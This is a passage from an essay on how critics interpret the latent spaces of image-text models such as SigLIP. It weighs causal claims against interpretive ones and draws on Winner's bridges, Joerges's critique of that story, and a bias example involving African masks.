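Critics of latent space also make causal claims. Boisnard argues that training datasets work like archives whose "discursive formations crystallize within latent space". If he is right, training on different captions should produce a different space, which an experiment can test. His comparison of SigLIP's ranking to the vocabulary of contemporary criticism can be illuminating without a causal claim. Readers can judge it by how well it fits the ranking, as they would judge an interpretation of a novel.

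The evidence a critic needs also depends on how general the claim is. Heyndels points out that the neutrality thesis, as philosophers usually understand it, is that artefacts can never contain values. One possible counterexample refutes it, even if nobody ever built the object. Winner's bridges can therefore count against the thesis even if his account of their history is wrong. Similarly, the invented museum shows that a latent space could be political in the narrow sense, but it is not evidence about SigLIP.

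Joerges shows how a story can change when people forget this difference. In the later versions of the bridge story he collected, Moses had become an architect and his parkways were the only roads to the beaches. These changes made the story simpler and the exclusion seem more complete. The African masks example could easily become a similar legend if people repeat the scores without the phrases that produced them.

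Interpretation would also improve the experiment. A historian of African art might object to the search for "masterpieces", because the word belongs to a tradition that celebrates named artists, and museums often don't know who carved a mask. Balanced captions about politics would not remove the masks' disadvantage in that search, and the researchers would need a second search phrase to detect it.
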